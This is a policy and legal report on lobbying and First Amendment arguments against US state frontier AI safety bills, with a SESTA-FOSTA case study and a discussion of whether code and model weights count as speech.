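# Free-speech arguments and technology-industry lobbying against frontier AI bills

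## The bills, the groups and the legal terms

Frontier AI bills would impose safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually identify those developers by the computing power used to build a model, the cost of training it or the company's revenue. California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with lighter duties.

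Organisations that defend free speech or open-source software (software published for others to use and change) have opposed some of these bills, and so have AI companies, their investors and their trade associations. The advocacy groups and the industry have sometimes used the same arguments, and observers dispute why. They may have reached the same view separately, or company money or lobbying tactics may have brought them together. The reason does not determine whether the arguments are right, since a court would judge them on their merits. But it helps determine whether a legislator who hears the same objection from a civil-liberties group and a company has heard two independent opinions.

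### Four bills

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom was the most demanding of the four bills. Its successor, SB 53, left out many of the most contested parts, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, changed substantially after the legislature first passed it, so the terms that apply are those of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

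| Bill | Whom it covers | Main duty | Maximum civil penalty | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and of large fine-tuned versions of them | Follow a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold it from release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminently threaten public safety | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | California Legislature |
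| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a disclosure statement to file with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025; in force from 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
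| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026; first duties from 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |

Older summaries of the RAISE Act give different terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law-firm alert on the December signing, lists a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and a yearly independent audit. The amended Act contains neither. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing of the Illinois law to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level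 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

Unlike the three enacted laws, SB 1047 would have barred a developer from offering a covered model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The enacted laws instead require a large developer to publish on its website how it manages catastrophic risk, and the developer faces a fine if it does not follow that document. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current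 disclosure statement on file, but the items the statutes list for that statement cover the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety.

Which constitutional objection applies to a bill depends on this difference, because a ban on release restricts what a developer may put out, while a duty to publish compels the developer to speak.

SB 1047 excluded harm from a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information elsewhere. The New York and Illinois laws have a similar exclusion, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists one for SB 53. So a developer would not be responsible under any of the four for a model that repeats what is in a public textbook.

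Penalties shrank after SB 1047. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that bill's penalties of 10 and 30 percent of the cost would have been $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislature wrote the same dollar amounts into the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. The main penalty sections in New York and Illinois apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report on it, but those sections set no fine for failing to do so.

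Support for SB 1047 fell as it moved through the legislature. According to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. In late August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9.

### Compute thresholds and open weights

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers to improve the model's outputs. A law with a compute threshold covers a model once the arithmetic used to train it exceeds a set number of operations, each roughly a single multiplication or addition. All four bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The smallest computing cluster that SB 1047 regulated could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, so at full capacity it would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and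 a half days.

Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But it is only a proxy for danger. The fullest discussion of its weaknesses is in *SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which backed the bill. In June 2024, when the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold, the committee conceded that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be capable of critical harm and that models trained with 10²⁶ might turn out to be harmless. The European Union had set its comparable threshold at 10²⁵. SB 1047's second condition, the $100 million cost, could eventually exclude a dangerous model, because computing gets cheaper. SB 53 and the later laws dropped the cost condition and use company revenue to decide which developers have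 the heavier duties.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with the main models behind ChatGPT, or release them as *open weights*, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter. When Meta posted the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it gave up the ability to switch off the copies that others downloaded. People often call such models open source, although strictly that term also covers the code and information needed to rebuild the model.

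Both sides of the later dispute accept that releasing a model openly has benefits and drawbacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that outside experts can inspect an open model and bad actors can alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, a short round of extra training on new data that can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Under SB 1047, whoever fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell short of these thresholds, the original developer still had duties regarding the altered copy.

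The committee doubted that a developer could meet such duties. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). It compared that figure with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A stranger could therefore change a model with a tiny fraction of the training that would make them responsible for it. The enacted laws have no separate fine-tuning threshold of this kind, but posting weights still counts as deployment in New York and Illinois, because both states define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying.

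### Who the actors are

Civil-liberties groups are non-profits whose stated mission is to defend individual rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), based in San Francisco, litigates and campaigns on digital rights. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) began by defending free speech on university campuses and now also takes many off-campus cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) works on the full range of constitutional rights, partly through state affiliates.

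Open-source organisations have a more practical stake, because they make or distribute the software that a bill might restrict. They include Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes models. Hugging Face also belongs in this group because it runs the best-known site for downloading open models, but it is a company with commercial interests to protect.

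Policy institutes publish research and testimony, funded by foundations, individuals and in some cases companies. The R Street Institute favours free markets and limited government, and the Cato Institute is libertarian. Both would probably distrust a new technology regulator whoever funded their work, so their motives are hard to infer from their conclusions alone.

Trade associations represent the companies that fund them. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three among SB 1047's opponents: the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in general; TechNet, a network of technology executives; and Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition that describes itself as centre-left. A fourth trade association, NetChoice, regularly sues states over internet laws on First Amendment grounds. This report classes it as a trade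 association because its members are companies, though its court briefs can closely resemble those of a civil-liberties group.

Two investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, come up repeatedly. Andreessen Horowitz, often written a16z, is a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, and Y Combinator funds and trains very young companies. Their interests overlap with those of the large AI developers but also differ, because a rule that a large developer can afford to follow may ruin a start-up.

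The developers that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded; Google, which owns the DeepMind laboratory; and Meta, which released the Llama models. Their positions differ, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Among the bills' supporters, state senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores carried the RAISE Act. In California, "sponsor" can also mean an outside organisation that promotes a bill. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, tied to the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. According to the California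 Legislature's *SB 53*, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, by then called Encode, also sponsored that bill, along with the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety legislation.

None of these labels predicts a position on a given bill. In March 2024, for example, EFF took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 and made no First Amendment argument in its letter.

### First Amendment terms

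The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. It applies to Congress and the states, but not to private companies. A speech objection to a frontier AI bill is a claim that the bill breaks this rule or discourages lawful expression.

A *prior restraint* is a government rule that stops expression before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against the Nixon administration when it sought a court order to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. The prior-restraint argument applies most naturally to SB 1047's ban on release, though the bill did not make developers wait for a state licence and let them make the first judgment of risk.

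*Compelled speech* is a government requirement to say or publish something that the speaker would not otherwise say. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite the pledge. States may still require many factual disclosures from businesses, such as product warnings, so a developer that objects to publishing a safety framework has to show that the First Amendment forbids that requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine expected that the federal government might make a compelled-speech argument against the RAISE Act.

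Much then depends on whether a rule is *content-based*, meaning it applies because of what the speech says, or *content-neutral*, meaning it applies regardless of the message. A city's ban on political posters alone is content-based, while a ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral.

Courts normally apply *strict scrutiny* to a content-based rule, which means the government must prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Courts usually apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a content-neutral rule, which must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Court used this test in 1997 to uphold a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations.

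A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back lawful speech for fear of a penalty. A university laboratory might decide not to publish a harmless model's weights because its lawyers cannot tell whether it would be legally responsible for changes other people make later. This can happen even if the law is never applied to the laboratory, which makes the effect hard to measure.

All of these tests apply only if the law restricts or compels speech. If a court decided that releasing model weights is conduct with no expressive element, a state would ordinarily need only a rational reason to ban their release, and almost any safety law could meet that standard.

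## Three explanations for the overlap

Observers have suggested three main explanations for why a company and a civil-liberties group make the same speech objection. *Principled agreement* means the group and the company reached the position independently, each for its own reasons. *Shared funding* means company money shaped what the group said or which bills it chose to fight. *Tactical borrowing* means the company adopted the group's argument because it persuades people, whether or not the group joined in.

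All three explanations can hold at once, because they describe different people's conduct. A group could oppose a bill out of long-held conviction, accept a donation from a company that likes its view, and later hear the company's lobbyist repeat its argument at a hearing. The explanations conflict only if the money changed the group's position, because that position would then not be independent. Money can also have a weaker effect. It may pay for more lawyers to argue what the group already believed, or shift the group's attention from one bill to another, and everything the group publishes may still be sincere. Researchers who study corporate giving try to measure such effects across many groups.

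### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but each explanation leads one to expect a somewhat different public record.

| Test | Principled agreement | Shared funding | Tactical borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: who made the argument first? | The group made it before the company had a stake or gave money | The group's position or priorities shift after the money arrives | The company takes it up after the group has made it familiar |
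| Consistency: who keeps the position when it becomes costly? | The group keeps it even when it hurts companies | The group softens or goes quiet when it would hurt a donor | The company drops it once a deal meets its commercial needs |
| Content: are the reasons the same? | Same conclusion, different reasons | The group's reasons move towards the donor's | The company adds the group's reasons to its own complaints about cost |
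| Targets: which bills does each ignore? | The group fights similar bills whether or not donors care | The group skips bad bills that donors favour | The company raises the speech argument only against bills that cost it money |

Consistency is probably the most informative test, but it only works when the company's interest conflicts with the group's principle, as in the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. If a group made an argument ten years before a donation, the timing rules out that the donation created the argument, but not that it kept the group making it.

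### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle wrote in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, is the best-known account of moral and commercial interests backing the same rule. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition.

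Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written some 16 years later, stated the theory more exactly: durable social regulation develops when two distinctly different groups demand it. The Baptists supply a public moral case, and the bootleggers spend part of their expected profit on political support. Yandle thought both were necessary. He also stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would lose their customers. He gave the example of the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement, as did producers of the dirtier coal of the eastern United States.

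In a later book, summarised by the John Locke Foundation (2015), Yandle and Adam C. Smith distinguished four forms the pairing can take. Bootleggers may covertly adopt Baptist rhetoric, which is tactical borrowing. The two groups may pursue the same goal separately, which is close to principled agreement. Bootleggers may also support Baptist groups, which could involve shared funding. In the fourth form, government leads a coalition of both. According to the Carolina Journal, the book defines Baptists by an "avowed" moral purpose, so the theory applies whether or not they are sincere.

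Yandle was explaining why rules get made. An alliance against a rule needs less agreement than one for it. Supporters of a bill must settle on a text, while opponents can ask for the same vote even if they want different alternatives or none. An opposing alliance is also easier to break, because a sponsor can amend the bill until the company can accept it without addressing the group's objection. If the amended rule burdens the company's rivals more than the company, the company may even switch to supporting it, becoming a bootlegger in Yandle's original sense. In one defection Yandle described, Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which had fought the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases, in 1998, and Shell's chairman spoke of promoting gas in countries with large coal reserves.

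Moral arguments work against rules as well as for them. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Susan Dudley applied the theory of that name to a deregulatory period and found that which kind of moral argument wins can vary dramatically between administrations. A company has an obvious reason to oppose a bill that would cost it money, so the question is why it argues about speech instead of cost.

### Convergence and coordination

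Two organisations *converge* when they reach similar conclusions, and they *coordinate* when they work together to reach or promote them. Joint letters, shared staff, and drafts that one organisation wrote and the other used are evidence of coordination. Similar conclusions are not evidence of it, because lawyers who read the same bill against the same precedents will often find the same fault.

Shared wording is harder to judge. A long sentence that appears in two documents suggests common drafting, but a stock phrase such as "free and open internet" suggests very little. Coordination means that the groups' opinions are not fully independent. It does not prove bad faith, since groups sign letters with allies they would oppose on most other subjects.

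### The SESTA-FOSTA fight

A dispute over internet law in 2017 and 2018 shows how these tests work. Congress was considering two bills aimed at websites that carried advertisements for sex trafficking, mainly the classified-advertising site Backpage. The Senate bill was the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), and the House bill was the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Both would narrow Section 230, the 1996 provision under which users, not websites, are generally liable for what users post. Websites could already face federal criminal charges, which Section 230 had never blocked, and the bills would also expose them to more state prosecutions and private lawsuits.

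The large internet companies and the civil-liberties groups both opposed SESTA at first. The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Twitter, objected in its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act* in August 2017. The same week, the ACLU (2017), EFF and five other non-profits wrote to the Senate's leaders against the bill. On 3 November, according to Fortune (2017), the association reversed its position, praising an amended text in its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise*. EFF kept opposing the legislation until it passed in March 2018 and challenged it in court that year.

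**Timing.** The civil-liberties groups were making the argument well before SESTA. In March 2015, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit in Washington, filed a joint brief on Section 230 in a lawsuit against Backpage (EFF, 2015). In its first post against SESTA, EFF recalled helping to fight the speech restrictions in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, passed two years before Google was founded (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2017). Google's money therefore cannot have created EFF's general position. It could still have strengthened the later campaigns, as critics claimed in Consumer Watchdog's *Google-Funded Campaign to Defend Internet Law* (2017), a report by organisations that wanted Backpage held liable. They counted more than $4.75 million from Google to CDT since 2011, and pointed to $1 million that EFF received in 2011 from the settlement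 of a privacy lawsuit against Google. Google replied, in Consumer Watchdog's *Google Targeted Over Child Sex-Trafficking Claims*, that it supported groups such as EFF for their work on many issues, including privacy and surveillance reform.

**Consistency.** After 3 November the association and the groups disagreed in public. EFF replied that the compromise had the same fundamental flaws as the original and that Amazon and eBay could absorb the new legal risk while small start-ups could not. In another post, EFF accused the association of endorsing a bill that would give its own members "a massive competitive advantage". The ACLU (2017) welcomed the amendment as an improvement but still opposed the bill. On 12 March 2018, EFF (2018) was still asking the Senate to reject both bills, arguing that websites would remove lawful posts to protect themselves.

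EFF's persistence is only weak evidence that the companies did not dictate the groups' positions. Google would have kept its full legal protection had EFF won, so the campaign did not clearly hurt the company. A suspicious reader could say that the companies gave way in public and left the non-profits to carry on. Consumer Watchdog quoted congressional aides who had said in 2014 that companies like Google opposed a trafficking bill but would not speak out against it. This shows that the companies had a reason to stay quiet, but it does not establish that they had an arrangement with EFF. Consumer Watchdog also conceded that the extent of Google's role in Backpage's defence was unclear.

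The civil-liberties groups wrote mainly about censorship of users, while the Internet Association's August statement mostly discussed lawsuits and liability and mentioned "speech implications" in one clause beside economic ones. The association used more speech arguments at a Senate hearing in September, where its general counsel warned that the bill could embolden foreign powers that wanted to suppress speech, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*. The same day, the association announced that it supported the bill's goals and was working on amendments. Its November endorsement contained no speech argument and said that the changes would "protect good actors". Both sides did make one practical point in August, that new liability could discourage websites from looking for trafficking material.

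The association's conduct fits tactical borrowing fairly well, since it used the speech argument while it wanted changes and dropped the argument once it got them. But a company that sincerely values free expression, and values legal certainty more, would act the same way. EFF and its alliesborrowed too, making the commercial argument that the bill would protect large platforms from smaller competitors.

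Comparing which laws the groups opposed is the least conclusive test here. Consumer Watchdog listed earlier bills and state laws that EFF, CDT and their allies had fought, including laws in Washington, New Jersey and Tennessee. These threatened both Google's legal protection and the groups' principles, so we would expect the groups to oppose them whether the explanation was principled agreement or shared funding. A better test would be whether the groups opposed a speech restriction that Google wanted or did not mind.

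The lawsuit is slightly more informative. As EFF describes it, the five plaintiffs were the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive, a massage therapist and an advocate for sex workers, none of them a large platform. EFF represented them alongside Robert Corn-Revere, who moved to FIRE during the case. They lost in July 2023, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023). But the court read the law narrowly, as a ban on aiding and abetting crimes that does not cover general advocacy about prostitution or general safety advice to sex workers. EFF had thus spent five years on a case for plaintiffs whose interests differed from those of the companies that had settled, as we would expect if the overlap came from principled agreement.

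Opponents of the bill coordinated with one another, but not with the Internet Association. Only non-profits signed the August letter. On 7 November, four days after the association changed sides, CDT (2017), EFF and ten other organisations sent a second letter that repeated parts of the first almost word for word. This time the signatories included R Street, the conservative group FreedomWorks, and Engine, which represents start-ups. The letter also had new passages on the cost to small businesses. EFF had already made that commercial argument in its August post, so Engine need not have been its source.

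The industry was also divided. In December, Engine (2017) endorsed the House bill with its proposed amendments. Yet Politico's *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry* later listed Engine and NetChoice among the groups trying to stop or weaken the legislation. The i2Coalition's *Statement On Passage Of “Allow States and Victims to Fight Online* expressed disappointment at the result and stressed that smaller internet businesses relied heavily on Section 230. Disney, 21st Century Fox and Oracle backed the bill alongside anti-trafficking campaigners. A news report republished by Consumer Watchdog called the three companies rivals of the internet platforms. Yandle's original pairing of moral and commercial interests was therefore on the side that wanted the law.

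### Limits of the method

These tests compare public records with predictions, but people with different motives can leave the same record. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) collected three explanations for Facebook's support for SESTA. Congressional staff and industry officials told the *New York Times* that Facebook hoped to repair its relations with both parties. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Sandberg, the chief operating officer, overrode her policy team after women in Washington lobbied her. Executives at smaller companies suspected that Facebook wanted a law that its competitors could not afford. Even people close to the decision disagreed, and all three accounts may be partly true.

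Money is also hard to trace because, according to Consumer Watchdog, EFF did not disclose its donors' names, so outsiders could not compare the dates of most gifts with its positions. The critics inferred that Google was a likely source of the growth in EFF's revenue from $5.3 million in 2011 to over $17 million in 2015. But midway through that period, Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance also gave many individuals a reason to donate.

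A group's silence on a bill is especially easy to misread. The group may ignore the bill because a donor likes it, but also because its staff are busy, its members disagree, the bill seems likely to fail or another group is already handling it. A group missing from a joint letter may also have objected separately. The ACLU signed the joint letter of August 2017 but not the one of 7 November, when it sent the Senate its own letter opposing the bill. PEN America, the writers' organisation, also signed only the August letter, and neither joint letter explains why.

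## The claim that release rules are a prior restraint on code

The trade association Chamber of Progress put the code argument against SB 1047 bluntly. In a campaign page, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, it called the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech" and identified that speech as code. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Computer code is expression that the First Amendment protects.
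2. A model's weights are code, or carry the expression of the people who made the model.
3. A duty that a developer must meet before release stops that expression in advance.
4. Courts presume that such restraints are invalid.

The presumption is settled law, though it has exceptions. Lawyers mostly dispute the other three premises.

The Chamber cited two Supreme Court cases to support the claim that code is speech. *Reno v. ACLU* struck down limits on indecent material online, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* concerned violent video games. Both protect what people communicate through software, rather than the software itself. Two appeals-court cases on encryption exports support the claim better, but the Chamber did not mention them.

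The Chamber had not always made this argument. In a letter to the state Senate's judiciary committee on 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained about competition, start-ups and unworkable certifications, but raised no constitutional objection. Its campaign page is undated but responds to Senator Wiener's complaints about earlier criticism, so it is probably later. Others were already applying the argument to weights that spring, in comments to a federal agency studying open models. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that a comment led by CDT and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights might raise First Amendment problems. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits government power over the publication of open models. This order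 of events is consistent with the Chamber borrowing the argument as a tactic, although its lawyers may simply have studied the bill more closely after March. EFF, which had litigated the leading encryption case, left the argument out of its letter on the bill.

### What the encryption cases decided

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a licence to export his academic paper on it, the source code (the program text that people write and read) and a set of instructions in English. Under the rules, posting encryption software online could count as exporting it. Bernstein sued, with EFF representing him, and won. In May 1999 a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld his victory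 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

The panel found that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code also controls computers, but the panel refused to accept that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection. Under the licensing system, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film-censorship case, the Supreme Court had required licensing schemes to include a short, fixed time limit and prompt judicial review. The export rules had neither, so the panel held that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

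The judges stressed that their holding was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive. They did not decide whether the rules were content-based, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They noted that a prior restraint might be lawful if publication would directly and imminently imperil national security, but the government had not claimed that it would. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He thought the rules governed conduct, because most people who exported encryption code wanted to encrypt things, not discuss ideas.

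The panel's opinion has no legal force today. On 30 September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. EFF said it was confident of winning again, but the rehearing never took place. According to Bernstein's own site, cr.yp.to, the government first added a large exception to its rules, and the case went back to the trial court. At a hearing in October 2002 the government backed away from the rules, and the judge later dismissed the case as unripe, meaning not ready for a court to decide. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) interpreted this as a strategy of softening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Popular versions of the argument omit this ending. In June 2026 CounterPunch's opinion piece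 *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) argued that code is speech and AI models are code, so models are speech. It cited Bernstein's victory on appeal without mentioning that the opinion had been withdrawn.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it said that judges should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. It discussed intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural". The rules had changed during the appeal, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they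 were valid. Its ruling binds federal courts in four states, not including California.

A court may accept that code is speech and still uphold limits on distributing it. Rozenshtein recounts that in 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. Rozenshtein also revived the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech, since everything conveys information about itself. On Rozenshtein's reading, *Bernstein* means only that something can be speech even though it is code.

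### Weights that nobody can read

Bernstein's source code ran to fewer than four printed pages. It could not encrypt anything by itself, because he had left out a component, and he wrote it partly to show that the export rules were absurd. Model weights are very different. Rozenshtein set a few lines of code for a toy model beside the numbers that make up its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers meant. He concluded that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine, like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel did not address.

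In June 2024, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, answered the speech objections to SB 1047 in the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They added that no human writes a model's weights, because an automated process sets them during training. The Supreme Court has generally treated conduct as expressive when someone intends a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. The three argued that a list of billions of machine-made numbers meets neither condition.

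The best answer came a month later from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Michel Paradis, a law-firm partner who also teaches at Columbia, pointed out that nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. The First Amendment also doesn't require a clear message, since it protects instrumental music. He considered weights to be data representing a body of human writing that developers choose with care. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He argued that if an anthology is speech because an editor selected its contents, a language model should be too.

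Paradis seems right that readability cannot settle the question. A ban on a CD of protest songs would obviously restrict speech, although the disc looks blank. But somebody chose those songs, whereas nobody chooses the specific sentences a model will later produce. His comparison works best for a model that its makers built to hold a viewpoint. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model trained on trillions of words, especially if the law applies to models that can help cause mass casualties, regardless of their politics. Paradis also limited his claim to language models, excluding systems that play Go or predict how proteins fold, but SB 1047's threshold did not distinguish between them.

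### Speakers and listeners

Even if weights are not expression, the text that a large language model (LLM) produces might be. That question arose in a Florida federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She found that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Courthouse News reported. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman emphasized the words "at this stage". FIRE filed a brief arguing that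 the judge had departed from a long tradition of protecting new media. The parties later settled, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

Supporters of free-speech protection prefer *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said compiling and curating other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom extended this reasoning to AI companies, which choose training data, objectives and guardrails. In *AI + 1A* (2026), he criticised both Conway and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote separately in *Moody*, for looking for a human choice behind each output.

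Barthold thought the listener's side of the argument was stronger. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959 it had protected a Los Angeles bookseller from strict liability for obscene books, because that liability would lead him to stock fewer books and leave the public with less to read. Barthold argued that a state which pressures an AI company to withhold answers restricts the public in the same way.

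*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) rejects both arguments on the grounds that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech, and users cannot have a free-speech right to receive something that is not speech. The propaganda case is consistent with this reasoning because people wrote the propaganda.

Salib (2024) took a middle position. He agreed that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker. But the First Amendment also applies, less strictly, when government regulates listening or tools such as loudspeakers, and Salib placed AI output in this category. This seems the most plausible of the three views. Even he and his *Lawfare* co-authors accepted that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, which would be hard to explain if the output had no protection.

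### Licences and safety duties

Bernstein needed permission from officials who could refuse it for almost any reason. SB 1047, in the form that reached Newsom, gave no official that power, and the Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce it. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to treat a punishment for past speech as a prior restraint. By that standard, SB 1047's duty was probably not a prior restraint, though the threat of penalties could still chill speech. A court order against a particular release would have been much closer to the Pentagon Papers case. The disclosure duties in the later state laws raise the compelled-speech objection instead.

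Chamber of Progress was attacking an earlier draft, which looked more like licensing because developers had to file certifications, under penalty of perjury, with a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. The group said that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm, before testing had begun, that it had no hazardous capability. But Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein said that certification was only one of two ways to comply, since a developer that could not certify its model as safe could instead take precautions against dangerous uses. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed removing the exemption for certified models. The three scholars conceded that regulators could create a constitutional problem, for example by rejecting certifications unread or deliberately setting standards that nobody could meet.

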